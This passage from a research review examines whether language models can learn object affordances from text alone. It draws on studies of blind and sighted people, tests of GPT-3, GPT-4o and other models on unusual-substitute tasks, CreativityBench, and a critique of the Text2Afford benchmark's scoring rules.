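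Blind and sighted participants both gave more colours to objects that work better with many colours. Another group had rated how much having many colours would help each object's function, and these ratings correlated almost equally with the blind group's answers (0.82) and the sighted group's (0.84). Individual blind participants' answers correlated with the sighted average at 0.59, compared with 0.72 for individual sighted participants. Blind participants gave reasons such as colours catching a child's attention, whereas sighted participants often mentioned books they owned.

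Hauptman and colleagues put the same questions to a version of GPT-4 that takes only text and that they describe as trained exclusively on text. Its answers correlated at 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. They also compared the differences within each of the 30 pairs, such as how many more colours a fairy tale book has than a manual. On these differences, GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.60 with blind people's but only at 0.23 with sighted people's, and the latter correlation was not statistically significant. Blind and sighted people's answers correlated at 0.51.

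GPT-4's explanations should not be taken at face value, since it justified its answer about manuals with "Most I've seen", though it could not have seen any. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 had anything like the causal understanding they attribute to people or was drawing on a vast memory of text.

The study shows that people can connect what an object is for with how it looks without having seen it. But the participants already knew what a painkiller was for, while judging affordances often requires the reverse inference, from an object's shape and material to what someone could do with it.

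### What people do with objects

Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025), in *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, came closer to testing knowledge of use. Their participants were 30 sighted Turkish speakers and 30 who had been blind from birth or early life, 18 of whom could perceive light. Participants heard words for 20 objects that people handle, such as a spoon, 19 large objects, such as a bridge, and 20 animals. They had six seconds to convey each word by gesture alone, and later a minute to list features of the same things in writing.

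The two groups did not differ significantly in how many functional features, such as "used for writing", they listed for either large objects or things they could hold. Blind participants listed fewer colours for large objects and animals, but more features about the shape of objects. They also mentioned the texture of handled objects more often.

Blind participants produced gestures for fewer of the large objects and animals than sighted participants did, but the two groups did not differ significantly for handled objects. Their gestures for handled objects did differ in kind. For "spoon", sighted people mimed eating, while blind people tended to show the spoon's hollow. Across the handled objects, sighted participants mimed an action roughly one and a half times as often as blind participants, though Mamus and colleagues had expected no difference. It seems unlikely that the blind participants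 didn't know how to eat with a spoon, so the gesture probably reflects which feature came to mind, or which they thought a viewer would recognize.

These results concern general affordances, which feature counts measure only roughly. Two people can each list one use for a bridge but know very different amounts about bridges. Reaction times are a different kind of evidence, because they can show whether someone is prepared to act on an object.

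Ricciardi, Menicagli and colleagues (2017), in *Peripersonal space representation develops independently from visual experience*, asked blind and sighted participants to mime grasping. A beep first indicated which hand to use, and participants then started when they heard a small ball bounce on the left or right. When the ball sounded within reach, both groups started faster if it was on the same side as the hand they were using. Blind participants took an average of 391 milliseconds to start when the sides matched and 424 when they didn't, and sighted participants took 415 and 438. When the ball sounded out of reach, the side made almost no difference to either group.

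This fits Gibson's account, since the same ball is graspable only for someone who can reach it. In a further experiment, a voice calling "hey" suggested that another person was near the distant ball. The effect then also appeared for that ball, in both blind and sighted participants. Participants needed to hear where the ball was, but they did not need sight to register what it allowed them, or apparently someone else, to do.

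People also change their grip depending on what they will do next. *Anticipatory action planning in blind and sighted individuals* (2017) compared how people blind from early life, people who had lost their sight later and blindfolded sighted people reached for an object to pour from it or to place it somewhere. All three groups adjusted their movements to the purpose in much the same way.

### Tools in the brain

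Brain imaging can test whether blind people's knowledge of tools depends on the same regions as sighted people's. One such region, towards the back of the left side of the brain, responds more to pictures of tools than to pictures of other things, and also responds to the way tools typically move. In *Tool Selectivity in Left Occipitotemporal Cortex Develops Without Vision*, Peelen, Bracci and colleagues (2013) read words for tools, animals and large objects aloud to 14 people born blind and 16 sighted people, and found that the region responded more to tool words in the blind people too. *Left occipitotemporal cortex contributes to the discrimination of tool-associated hand actions* (2014) takes this as a sign that the region holds knowledge of what hands do with tools, not just what tools look like.

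*The Representation of Tools in Left Parietal Cortex* (2010) reports a similar result for an area further up that is involved in handling tools. Damage to part of this area can leave people unable to manipulate tools properly, even though they can still reach for and grasp things. The researchers located spots in the area by showing pictures to sighted people. They then found that these spots responded more strongly to tools than to other things, whether or not a person had ever been able to see.

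The imaging results suggest that knowledge of tools can develop in the usual brain regions without sight. They are weaker evidence about how much a person knows, because a brain response to the word "hammer" doesn't show whether the listener could work out that a hammer would also hold a door open.

Sight may still help with some judgements about shape. In *Early visual experience influences haptic cross-sectioning ability* (2026), people blind from early life did worse than others when they had to feel a solid object and choose the outline that a cut through it would produce. Some earlier studies found biases in how blind people recognize shapes by touch, while others found that they did as well as sighted people or better. The 2026 paper attributes its result to difficulty working out the outline from the solid, not to a poor understanding of the solid itself. Judging whether an odd-shaped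 block will pass through a slot may require a similar step, but the experiment did not test this.

### From blind people to language models

Sight is not necessary for knowing how to use a spoon if people who have never seen one know what it is for, can reach for it and can pick it up in a way that suits the next action. There is good evidence that people blind from birth can do this for common uses and nearby objects. The biggest gap in their knowledge was about colour, which rarely affects what an object can be used for. Colour can show whether a banana is ripe, for example, but it doesn't help in judging whether a shelf will hold a vase.

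Blind people learn about objects through their other senses as well as through language, so their knowledge doesn't show that text is enough. They handle spoons, hear balls bounce and walk across bridges. Even what they know about rhinos depends partly on experience, because a blind person who hears that a rhino is large and has a horn has felt large things and hard, pointed things. As with Harnad's zebra, the description combines words that experience has already given a meaning, and a text-only model has no such words to begin with. The results from blind participants therefore show that a person can learn about a particular kind of object mostly through language, but not that someone could learn about every kind that way.

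Blind people also live among sighted people and can ask them questions. Their knowledge shows that a person can learn about objects without seeing them, but not how much blind people would know if nobody around them could see. A language model similarly benefits from what sighted people have written, but during training it can't ask about what a sentence left out.

Gaps in blind people's knowledge are an equally poor guide to what models know. Hauptman and colleagues cite research in which all sighted participants but only half of blind ones labelled bananas yellow and polar bears white. Yet GPT-4 correctly gives pink as the colour of axolotls, a kind of salamander. A model can read far more than any person and remember more of it, so it may pick up facts that blind people seldom hear. It could also fail at something that any blind child learns from handling objects, such as by dropping a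 cup.

None of these experiments tested whether blind people could find a new use for an unfamiliar object or judge whether a particular damaged object still worked. A blind person could check the cracked mug by running a finger over its base, or by filling it and feeling whether the table got wet, but a text-only model can't do either.

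## Can language models tell which unusual object would do a job?

Most people have never dried their feet with a shirt, but they can tell that it would work. Psychologists have used examples like this since 2000 to test what a program can learn about objects from text. The earliest method they tested could not distinguish workable substitutes from useless ones. By 2025 one commercial model did about as well as people, but it had learned from both pictures and text, so its success doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone.

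### A towel, a shirt or a pair of glasses

In *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, Glenberg and Robertson (2000) wrote 18 short scenarios in which somebody needs an object for a job. In one, Erik has been wading barefoot in a lake and wants to dry his feet. Depending on the version, he uses a towel, his shirt or his glasses. In another, Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with clothes, leaves or water.

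The target was latent semantic analysis (LSA), a method of learning word meanings from text. Its inventors had proposed it as a theory of how people learn word meanings. LSA counts how often each word occurs in each of many passages, then compresses the resulting table into a vector of a few hundred numbers for each word. Researchers compare two words by calculating the cosine of the angle between their vectors *a* and *b*, *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|). The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, which means that the words are unrelated according to LSA.

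LSA could get the towel right without any information about what towels are like, because people often write about towels and drying together. That would be a recall shortcut, an answer based on a remembered link between an object's name and its use. Glenberg and Robertson chose unusual uses to prevent this. They also used LSA to check that the workable object was no more closely related to the job than the useless one. Then they asked 24 students to rate each sentence from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible). The table shows averages across the scenarios. Its ratings come from the students who did this task before a second one about how easy the sentences were to imagine.

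| Kind of object | Erik's version | LSA cosine with the job | Students' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Towel | 0.25 | 6.10 |
| Unusual but workable | Shirt | 0.06 | 4.32 |
| Unworkable | Glasses | 0.06 | 1.31 |

LSA could not separate the shirt from the glasses because Glenberg and Robertson had picked objects that it scored alike. The experiment therefore shows that people use information that LSA's scores lack. Glenberg and Robertson concluded, much more broadly, that a system of ungrounded symbols cannot, even in principle, capture the meaning of a new situation. Burgess (2000), who had helped to develop a method like LSA, defended such methods against them in *Theory and operational definitions in computational memory models*. However, a result about one method can't settle what every method could learn from text.

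Glenberg and Robertson proposed that readers understand a sentence in three steps. They link each noun to a real object or a perceptual memory of one, work out what the object affords, and check whether those affordances fit together as the grammar requires. Ordinary glasses don't afford drying feet, but a huge pair carved from sponge would. This example also gives some support to the idea that text can be enough, because a reader who has never seen sponge glasses can change their answer after reading a few words about them.

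Glenberg and Robertson had tried to invent uses that they had rarely or never come across themselves, so they thought it unlikely that the students were remembering that leaves can fill a pillow. They also doubted that anyone asked for a word associated with "pillow" would answer "leaves".

Another worry was that the unworkable objects might simply be odder. A second experiment addressed this by making each object workable in one scenario and unworkable in another. Kate, who is cleaning her kitchen after a party, can get down on her hands and knees to scrape beer off a floor tile but not off a ceiling tile. If she pushes a broom up in the air to remove gum, only the ceiling tile makes sense. Glenberg and Robertson report that across all their experiments, people found it trivially easy to tell sensible new situations from nonsense.

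### The same scenarios 22 years later

In *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022) gave the 18 scenarios to three text-only models. BERT and RoBERTa each have about 340 million parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion and was trained on far more text, about 300 billion tokens compared with BERT's 3.3 billion words.

The main measure was surprisal, which is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to a word in its context. A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of one in 1,024 has 10 bits. If a model has learned that shirts can dry feet and glasses can't, "glasses" should have the higher surprisal.

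GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so when it predicts "glasses" in "He used his glasses to dry his feet", it has not yet processed "to dry his feet". At that point, only the earlier sentence about Erik needing to get dry indicates what the object will be used for. Jones and colleagues therefore measured GPT-3's surprisal both for the object alone and averaged over the object and the rest of the sentence.

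GPT-3's surprisal was higher for the unworkable objects than for the workable ones on both measures (*p* = 0.003 and *p* = 0.010, where *p* is now the chance of a difference this large if there were no real effect). None of the BERT or RoBERTa measures showed this difference. RoBERTa's surprisal and one BERT measure did distinguish the usual object from the unusual but workable one, as LSA had, but GPT-3's surprisal did not. The smaller models seem to have learned which objects usually go with a task, such as towels with drying, while GPT-3 seems to have learned something closer to whether the object would work.

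GPT-3 had never processed an image and had no body, yet its predictions distinguished workable new uses from unworkable ones. This refutes the strongest version of the earlier claim.

Jones and colleagues then tested whether GPT-3's predictions could account for people's judgements. They recruited 142 students and kept 123 after excluding some for reasons such as failing attention checks. Each student rated only one version of each scenario, so nobody could compare the shirt directly with the glasses. GPT-3's surprisal for the object accounted for 13% of the variation in ratings (R² = 0.13), more than any other model measure. Whether the object was workable accounted for 34%. Adding workability to GPT-3's surprisal greatly improved the predictions, so people were responding to something about workability that the surprisal did not capture.

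The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-3. The students judged whether a sentence made sense, but GPT-3's result is based on surprisal, which measures how unlikely a word is to come next. An unlikely word can still describe something that works. Jones and colleagues allowed for how common each object's name is, but a writer might still be unlikely to mention a shirt at that point in the story. GPT-3 may well have contained more information about drying feet than this measure detected.

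They suggested that larger models trained on more text might close the gap, as GPT-3 had begun to do, or that text might be insufficient because people draw on bodily experience. They added that the results fit other explanations equally well, such as that the models lack innate concepts or any ability to deliberate.

Work cited by Jones and colleagues gives some evidence that the missing information was perceptual. In 2012, Brendan Johns and Michael Jones combined word statistics with perceptual features that people had listed for words, and applied the result to the same scenarios. The usual objects then came out closest to the action, followed by the workable ones and then the unworkable ones, as in people's ratings. But the perceptual information that fixed the problem came from people describing what they knew, so they could supply it without pictures.

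### A coffee lid or a plant pot

Erik's shirt and glasses are both weakly associated with drying. A test is harder for a model that relies on association if the useless object is the one most closely linked to the job. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) designed the problems in *Imitation versus Innovation* this way. One involved holding a hot cup of coffee without its usual cardboard sleeve. The choices were a coffee lid, which people associate with the sleeve but which wouldn't help; a plant pot, which could insulate the cup; and an irrelevant succulent.

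The same objects also appeared in a question about which one goes best with the usual tool, where the lid was the right answer. The 42 children, aged three to seven, chose the associated object 88.4% of the time, and the 30 adults chose it 84.9% of the time. When they needed a substitute, the children chose the useful object 85.2% of the time and the adults 95.7%. Both groups could therefore recognize the association and ignore it when it didn't help.

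Yiu and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, text-davinci-003, an early version of Claude, FLAN-T5 and Bloomz. The models were almost as good as people at choosing which objects go together but much worse at choosing a substitute. They tended to pick the coffee lid again, as we would expect if they were using a recall shortcut.

Yiu and colleagues tested DALL-E 2, which generates pictures from captions, to see whether the problems were difficult because they are partly visual. It was reasonably good at showing typical tools in use, but when a caption described an unusual tool, it couldn't put the objects together in a way that would do the job. This suggests that training on captioned images was not enough for DALL-E 2. But the result is weak evidence about knowledge of affordances, because drawing an unfamiliar arrangement of objects is a separate skill, and many people who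 would choose the plant pot couldn't draw it around a cup.

The children had years of experience seeing and handling cups, lids and pots. Their success shows that the problems aren't very hard for someone with that experience, but it doesn't show which part of the experience they needed.

### When the models caught up

In a 2023 article for The Conversation, Arthur Glenberg and Cameron Jones, a lead author from each of the two studies of Erik's feet, gave examples of GPT-3's mistakes. It chose a stone over a paper map for fanning barbecue coals, a hairpin over a warm thermos for smoothing a wrinkled skirt, and a hamburger bun over a paper sandwich wrapper for covering someone's hair at work. GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text, answered all three correctly. Glenberg and Jones couldn't repeat the surprisal analysis because GPT-4's word probabilities were not available at the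 time.

Glenberg and Jones still found a new example that GPT-4 got wrong. It answered that a cup with its bottom cut off would hold water better than a light bulb with its bottom cut off. Water would run straight through the cup, whereas the bulb could be turned over and used as a small bowl. The question described both cuts, so GPT-4 didn't need a picture to know what state the objects were in, but it did need to work out what the cuts would do. A handful of questions can't support Glenberg and Jones's conclusion that a model without a humanlike body, senses and purposes will never understand language as people do, particularly when GPT-4 had just correctly answered three that its predecessor failed.

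Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) ran a larger test of the same ability. They wrote 20 new tasks in which the usual tool is missing and the participant has to choose an unlikely replacement, such as a table tennis racket for digging a hole. Because the tasks were new, the answers couldn't have been in a model's training text.

When the objects appeared as words, people chose correctly 88.2% of the time. GPT-4o scored 86.0% when prompted to work through the problem step by step before answering. The older GPT-3.5 did considerably worse. The 2.2-point gap between GPT-4o and people is less than half a task out of 20, which is weak evidence that people are better.

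The researchers made the tasks harder by offering nine objects to choose from, which lowered the chance of guessing correctly to about 11%. Both people and models did worse, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored far above chance. More options make the test more convincing because a model has to reject more objects that might seem suitable from their names.

In another condition, the researchers replaced the words for the objects with pictures. The table gives scores for the ordinary prompt, which did not ask for step-by-step reasoning.

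| Model | Objects as words | Objects as pictures | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 83.3% | +2.0 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3% | 47.3% | −28.0 points |

GPT-4o gained almost nothing from pictures, which is unsurprising if it already had enough information about rackets in general. A picture of an ordinary racket mostly identifies the object as a racket, which the word already does. A picture would add more if it showed a broken handle that the text didn't mention.

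Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell by the equivalent of more than five tasks out of 20 when it was given pictures of the objects instead of their names. Its higher score with the names shows that it had the knowledge those tasks needed. Either it misidentified some of the pictures, or it was worse at using what it knew when the objects came as images. A low score from a vision-language model on a picture test is therefore poor evidence about what the model knows.

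The GPT models failed an item involving a cucumber and a ruler. People often write about both objects, so rare names can't explain the failure. Getting one item wrong on every attempt lowers a model's score by five points, more than twice the gap between GPT-4o and people. A model can therefore have a similar average score to people but make quite different mistakes, including some that might surprise them.

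### Did pictures make the difference?

Training on images may not explain why GPT-4o succeeded where GPT-3, a text-only model, failed. GPT-4o also came several years later and learned from much more text, and its developers had trained it further to follow instructions and answer questions.

In this line of research, only the comparison between BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3 excludes images entirely. GPT-3, which has about 500 times as many parameters as BERT, was the only one of the three to distinguish workable from unworkable objects. A larger model and more text can therefore produce some of the improvement without images. The comparison doesn't show how much further a text-only model would have improved, or whether it would have reached 86%.

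Training on images also did not guarantee a good result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could take pictures as input, but when the task was given in words, it scored six points below GPT-4o and well below people. If images provided the crucial knowledge, we would still need to explain why Claude benefited less from them.

Familiarity with the questions is a more serious concern for the older scenarios. Glenberg and Robertson put all their materials on a public website in 2000, and later papers and articles repeated them. GPT-4 might have learned some of the answers that way, and Glenberg and Jones raise a related possibility. But the website could have been in GPT-3's training data too, and GPT-3 still chose the hairpin. Familiarity also doesn't explain GPT-4o's score on tasks that Gjerde and colleagues had just written. New tasks can resemble old text, however. Someone has probably written about digging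 with a frying pan, and a model might extend that use to a table tennis racket because the two have similar shapes or because people describe them in similar words.

The testing method also changed. Jones and colleagues measured GPT-3's surprisal at words in a story, while Gjerde and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose, and in some runs to reason first. Some of the apparent progress may come from asking a clearer question. Both studies gave the model the objects' names, unlike Jiang and colleagues' guessing game with hidden objects, so neither result shows how much the model relied on physical properties.

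These studies give little support to the idea that a model needs pictures to choose a good substitute. They show that a text-only model can do part of this task and that a vision-language model can do nearly all of it. Attributing the difference to images would require comparing models that are alike except for visual input.

### Text-only models on newer tasks

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the Erik scenarios or the coffee-sleeve problems on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest substitute is *CreativityBench*, a much larger set of written tasks by Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026). They used GPT-5.2 to list about 3,800 household objects with their parts, the physical properties of each part and what someone could do with it. They then chose uses from this list and invented a situation that called for each one. They had in mind uses such as opening a sealed box with the hard, sharp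 tip of a key.

In each of about 14,000 tasks, the model gets a written description of the situation and of all the objects present, including properties such as the material and rigidity of each part. It has to name both the object and the part to use. This is a stricter test than choosing between a shirt and glasses, but the description supplies much of what a person would learn by looking.

Qian and colleagues tested ten models, some of which take only text. The table shows five of them. The last column shows how correctly each model explained the use, as rated out of 5 by another model. It covers only the tasks where the model being rated had chosen the right object and part.

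| Model | Takes images? | Right object | Right object and part | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | No | 62.5% | 25.9% | 2.65 |
| Llama 3 70B | No | 55.3% | 21.5% | 2.72 |
| GPT-5 Nano | Yes | 57.2% | 11.9% | 2.82 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 52.1% | 18.2% | 3.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 35.5% | 16.7% | 3.05 |

The text-only Qwen3-32B chose the right object more often than any other model in the study. This would be surprising if models needed pictures to learn to find new uses for household objects. The result shows that a text-only model can compete with strong vision-language models on written problems of this kind, but it doesn't show that images are useless, because the models differ in many other ways.

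GPT-5.2 gave much better explanations when it chose correctly, but it had written the reference answers that the judge compared them with, which may have raised its ratings. Each model's explanations also come from a different set of tasks, so the ratings aren't directly comparable.

The low scores for naming the part are harder to interpret, because people improvise in many ways and an answer that differs from GPT-5.2's might still work. An automatic check removed only the tasks for which another language model found an equally good or better solution. A model that would open the box with the key's serrated edge instead of its tip probably still understands how a key can be used. The object scores seem a better guide to whether a model can recognize a useful substitute, though they also depend on GPT-5.2 having been right about what would work.

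Familiarity still seems to matter, since models did better when the use was common or one that people would find natural in an emergency. Adding more objects lowered their scores, as it had in the nine-option condition, but adding objects with uses similar to the right one's often helped, perhaps because they indicated what kind of action the job needed. Gains from increasing model size shrank as models got larger. Within the Qwen3 family, the score for object and part rose from 18.8% with 4 billion parameters to 24.8% with 14 billion, but only to 25.9% with 32 billion.

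*Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, describes a version with pictures. Each of its 333 test tasks begins with a generated image of a scene, and the model can get closer views of objects and parts before it answers. The best model without special training, Qwen3-VL-32B, chose the right object and part in 24.0% of tasks, and GPT-5.4 did so in 19.2%. These scores are close to those on the written tasks, but the tasks and procedure differed, so the comparison can't show whether the pictures helped.

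A model can look at the right object and still not choose it. In 75% of the cases where Qwen3-VL-32B picked the wrong object, it had already asked for a closer look at the right one. *Beyond APIs* (2026) found a similar pattern in 13 vision-language models that had to choose physical tools from a picture of a scene. Most failures came from choosing a tool with a similar function to the right one. The paper attributes this to poor knowledge of what tools are for, not poor perception. But it also reports that specialized object-detection programs did substantially better than the models, so poor perception may also have contributed.

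Qian and colleagues then gave a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, extra training on how to inspect objects and connect their properties to possible uses, using examples from 868 other tasks with different scenes and objects. On the picture version of the repurposing tasks, its score for object and part rose from 15.6% to 41.7%. Some of that gain may come from learning what sort of answer scores well on the benchmark, since the training and test tasks drew on the same list of uses. But the test pictures hadn't changed, so a lack of visual input can't explain the model's low score before the training.

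## What did the Text2Afford benchmark show about affordances in text?

Unlike the deliberately unusual stories about Erik's feet and Marissa's pillow, Adak and colleagues' 2024 benchmark, Text2Afford, mostly asks about ordinary actions, such as whether a person can lift a sword or sit on a bench. The models of the time scored poorly, which seems to support the view that text is not enough. But the scores are hard to interpret because the paper describes two different ways of calculating them, and the pictures in its image test often didn't show the object in question.

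### Fifteen actions for every object

The sentences come from XNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for testing whether one sentence follows from another. Adak and colleagues took 20,000 of the sentences, used software to pick out the noun phrases, and removed anything that wasn't a physical object or that people couldn't act on directly, such as a school. They wanted objects in less conventional settings than most object datasets provide, and they chose short sentences to give models little context. For example, the object "fish" comes from a sentence about a cat that eats every kind of fish except tuna.

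The finished dataset has 2,368 pairs of a sentence and an object. For each pair, annotators considered the same 15 actions: grasp, lift, throw, push, fix, ride, play, watch, sit on, feed, row, pour from, look through, write with and type on. Three annotators answered each of the resulting 35,520 questions on a scale from 0 (the action definitely can't be done) to 3 (it definitely can), and the majority view became the correct answer.

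Agreement between annotators averaged 0.68 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In a first pilot, 15 annotators judged 62 common objects and agreed very poorly. To reach even 0.68, the researchers ran a second pilot with 114 people, held question-and-answer sessions, kept 25 annotators and reviewed their answers over ten rounds.

Adak and colleagues concluded from the pilots that the task seems quite subjective without images. The lack of images probably did make it more subjective, but the wording of the task probably contributed too, since the first pilot used common objects that the annotators must have seen many times. Annotators were unsure what "watch" meant, because people can watch anything visible. Some asked whether "throw" applies to kittens, which a photograph wouldn't have helped them decide.

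The instructions also mixed up two questions by having annotators mark what people "typically do" with an object or what "can be done" with it. People seldom push benches, but a bench still affords pushing. In a published sample of the answers, benches are marked as liftable but not pushable, and fences as throwable but not liftable. A model that sensibly assumed anyone able to throw a fence could also lift it would get one of the two fence questions wrong.

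### How the models scored

The researchers gave each model the sentence and asked it to answer YES or NO to whether a human could do the action to the object. In a second condition, the prompt also contained five solved examples. The table shows nine of the models. The vision-language models in it also received pictures generated from the sentence.

| Model | Input | No examples | Five examples |
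|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-large | Text | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| FLAN-T5-xl | Text | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| FLAN-T5-xxl | Text | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3-8B | Text | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | Text | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Falcon-40B | Text | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Text and images | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| InstructBLIP with FLAN-T5-xl | Text and images | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| InstructBLIP with FLAN-T5-xxl | Text and images | 0.45 | 0.53 |

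Random answers scored 0.18. The best vision-language model beat the best text-only model by only 0.02 without examples and by 0.06 with them.

Adak and colleagues concluded that state-of-the-art models have trouble predicting affordances from text. But the models they tested were not the strongest available, even in 2024. They didn't include GPT-4, which had come out the year before.

### What does a score of 0.41 mean?

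According to the paper's main text, a possible action counts as correct only if the model scores it above every impossible action for the same object. YES counts as 1 and NO as 0, so the model has to answer YES to the possible action and NO to all the impossible ones. If it answers YES to even one impossible action, it gets no credit for that object.

An appendix describes a more lenient rule, which compares each possible action with each impossible one separately. The score is the share of comparisons in which the possible action ranks higher, with ties counted as wrong.

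The strict and pairwise rules can give very different scores. In the paper, an object has on average about two possible actions and 13 impossible ones. Suppose a model answers each question correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others. Under the strict rule, a possible action counts as correct with probability *q*¹⁴, because the model must get one YES and 13 NOs right. Under the pairwise rule, it must get only one of each right, so the expected score is *q*².

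| Rule | 88% of answers correct | 95% of answers correct | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.17 | 0.49 | about 0.01 |
| Pairwise | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.19 |

Judging by the last column, the researchers almost certainly used the pairwise rule to compute the published scores. For each object, the random baseline picks a number *k* from 0 to 9 and answers YES to *k* of the 15 actions, chosen at random. The probability that it answers YES to a given possible action and NO to a given impossible one is *k*(15 − *k*)/(15 × 14), which averages 0.186 over the ten values of *k*. The paper reports a baseline score of 0.18. Under the strict rule, the baseline would score below 0.03 even on an object with nine possible actions, the most in the dataset. These calculations rely only on the published description, and checking the released code would show which rule was used.

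ChatGPT's score of 0.41 means it answered about 64% of questions correctly if the score was calculated with the pairwise rule in the appendix, or about 94% if it was calculated with the strict rule in the main text. Both figures assume that ChatGPT was equally accurate on possible and impossible actions.

The pairwise rule also heavily penalizes a model that gives the same answer every time. About 14% of the questions concern possible actions, so a model that always answers NO gets about 86% right, but it scores zero because every comparison is a tie. That may be why two of the FLAN-T5 models did worse than random answers. They could have encoded a fair amount about objects and still scored 0.06 or 0.07 by giving the same answer to nearly every question. The five examples tripled FLAN-T5-xl's score, which is easier to explain if they changed how it answered than if they added information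 about thousands of objects.

### Were the small models really better?

Adak and colleagues also tested older text-only models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which assign each action a graded score instead of answering YES or NO. BERT-large scored 0.46 and RoBERTa-large 0.55. After training on 124 examples, they reached 0.58 and 0.77. Much larger models given five examples in their prompts still scored lower, so the researchers concluded that even the best models need such training.

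The comparison doesn't support this. Graded scores hardly ever tie, so a model that assigned them at random would win half its pairwise comparisons and score 0.5. A model that answered YES or NO at random would score at most 0.25 on average, because ties count as losses. BERT-large's 0.46 is therefore slightly below chance for graded scores, while ChatGPT's 0.41 is well above chance for YES/NO answers.

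Giving half credit for ties would put the two kinds of model on the same scale. Suppose a model answers YES to a share *t* of the possible actions and NO to a share *s* of the impossible ones. If the two kinds of answer are independent, the published score is *ts*, and the score with half credit is (*t* + *s*)/2. An average of two shares is never smaller than the square root of their product, so ChatGPT's published score of 0.41 would rise to at least √0.41, or 0.64, which is higher than BERT-large's score even after its extra training.

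The 124 examples that improved RoBERTa-large covered one possible and one impossible action for each of 62 objects, which seems far too little to teach a model what people can do with the objects in 2,368 new pairs. RoBERTa-large probably had much of this knowledge from text already, and the examples taught it to apply it to these questions. It scored 0.77, much better than guessing, without any training on images.

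### How well did people do?

The paper reports that humans predicted affordances correctly in 88% of cases, and in its conclusion describes human performance as superior. The figure comes from three postgraduate students who each answered 200 questions, chosen from those the original annotators had agreed on most. The students matched the majority answer 86%, 87% and 91% of the time.

This figure can't be compared with ChatGPT's 0.41, because the figure counts individual answers. It also covers only the questions that people found clearest, while the models also answered questions that had divided the annotators. A person who answered NO to everything would match the majority on about 86% of the whole dataset, and probably on a higher share of the high-agreement questions, since annotators agreed more readily about what can't be done.

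The table of scoring rules squares 0.88 to get 0.77, which assumes the students were equally good at both kinds of question. But if 14% of the questions were about possible actions, the students could also have been right 88% of the time by recognizing 93% of impossible actions and 57% of possible ones. They would then score 0.53, the same as the best vision-language model. The students probably did better than that, since the questions weren't difficult, but the published figure doesn't show whether they beat the models, or by how much.

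### Did the pictures help?

The objects appear only in sentences, without pictures, so Adak and colleagues obtained substitute images in two ways. They searched Visual Genome, a collection of 108,077 images, for the five that best matched each sentence, and they used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make five more from the sentence. They gave the vision-language models these pictures along with the sentence and the question. They told the models that the picture was an image of the object but might contain noise.

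The picture was often not of the object. Two people checked the generated pictures for a sample of 50 objects, and counted a picture as relevant only if both thought so. The first picture was relevant for 10 objects, and at least one of the five was relevant for 44. The prompt mentions only one image, so if a model received only the first, the picture was usually irrelevant. The check didn't cover the pictures from Visual Genome.

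Better pictures would not have solved the main problem, which is that Stable Diffusion had only the sentence to work from. It could draw a typical bench, but the sentence might not mention that this bench had a broken leg, so the pictures can't lower the error floor for a particular object. The annotators also worked from the sentence alone, so none of the correct answers depends on something that only a picture could show. At most, the test can measure whether a picture of a typical object helps a model use general knowledge.

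The closest thing to a matched comparison is between FLAN-T5-xxl, which scored 0.33 on text, and the version of InstructBLIP built on it, which scored 0.39 with retrieved images and 0.45 with generated ones. Dai, Li and colleagues (2023) explain in *InstructBLIP* that they kept the language model frozen and trained only a component that connects it to an image-processing network. This component turns a picture into a set of vectors, which the language model receives along with the text. Both systems therefore contain the same language model with the same internal settings, so training on images can't have changed the information about benches stored in it.

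The extra vectors may still have helped for reasons unrelated to what the picture showed. InstructBLIP's connecting component also takes in the text of the question, and Dai and colleagues trained it on a wide range of tasks, including questions about pictures that require outside knowledge. The component might have learned to produce vectors that help the language model answer questions in general. InstructBLIP's prompt was also longer and included an instruction to use both the description and the image.

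InstructBLIP might also simply have been more likely to answer YES when given generated images. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model correctly rejects 95% of impossible actions but accepts only 35% of possible ones. Its pairwise score is 0.95 × 0.35, or 0.33. If it becomes more likely to answer YES, so that it rejects 89% and accepts 51%, its score rises to 0.45. That matches the whole gain from generated images, yet the model is no better at telling possible actions from impossible ones. Psychologists measure that ability with *d*′, which separates it from a general tendency to answer YES, and *d*′ is about 1.25 in both cases. Giving InstructBLIP a blank or unrelated picture would have helped to distinguish these explanations from a real benefit of seeing the object.

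Images helped the smaller pair of models less consistently. FLAN-T5-xl scored 0.07 on text alone, while InstructBLIP, which is built on it, scored 0.12 with retrieved images and 0.16 with generated ones. With five examples in the prompt, however, the text-only model scored 0.21 and InstructBLIP scored 0.15 and 0.18. The larger InstructBLIP still did better than its text-only counterpart when given examples, scoring 0.48 and 0.53 against 0.39.

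CLIP, an older model that scores how well a text matches a picture, improved from 0.47 with text alone to 0.56 with retrieved images and 0.61 with generated ones. Testing the same model with and without images is a better design. But CLIP was trained to match text to images, not to work with text alone, so its low text-only score doesn't show that it lacked information about the objects.

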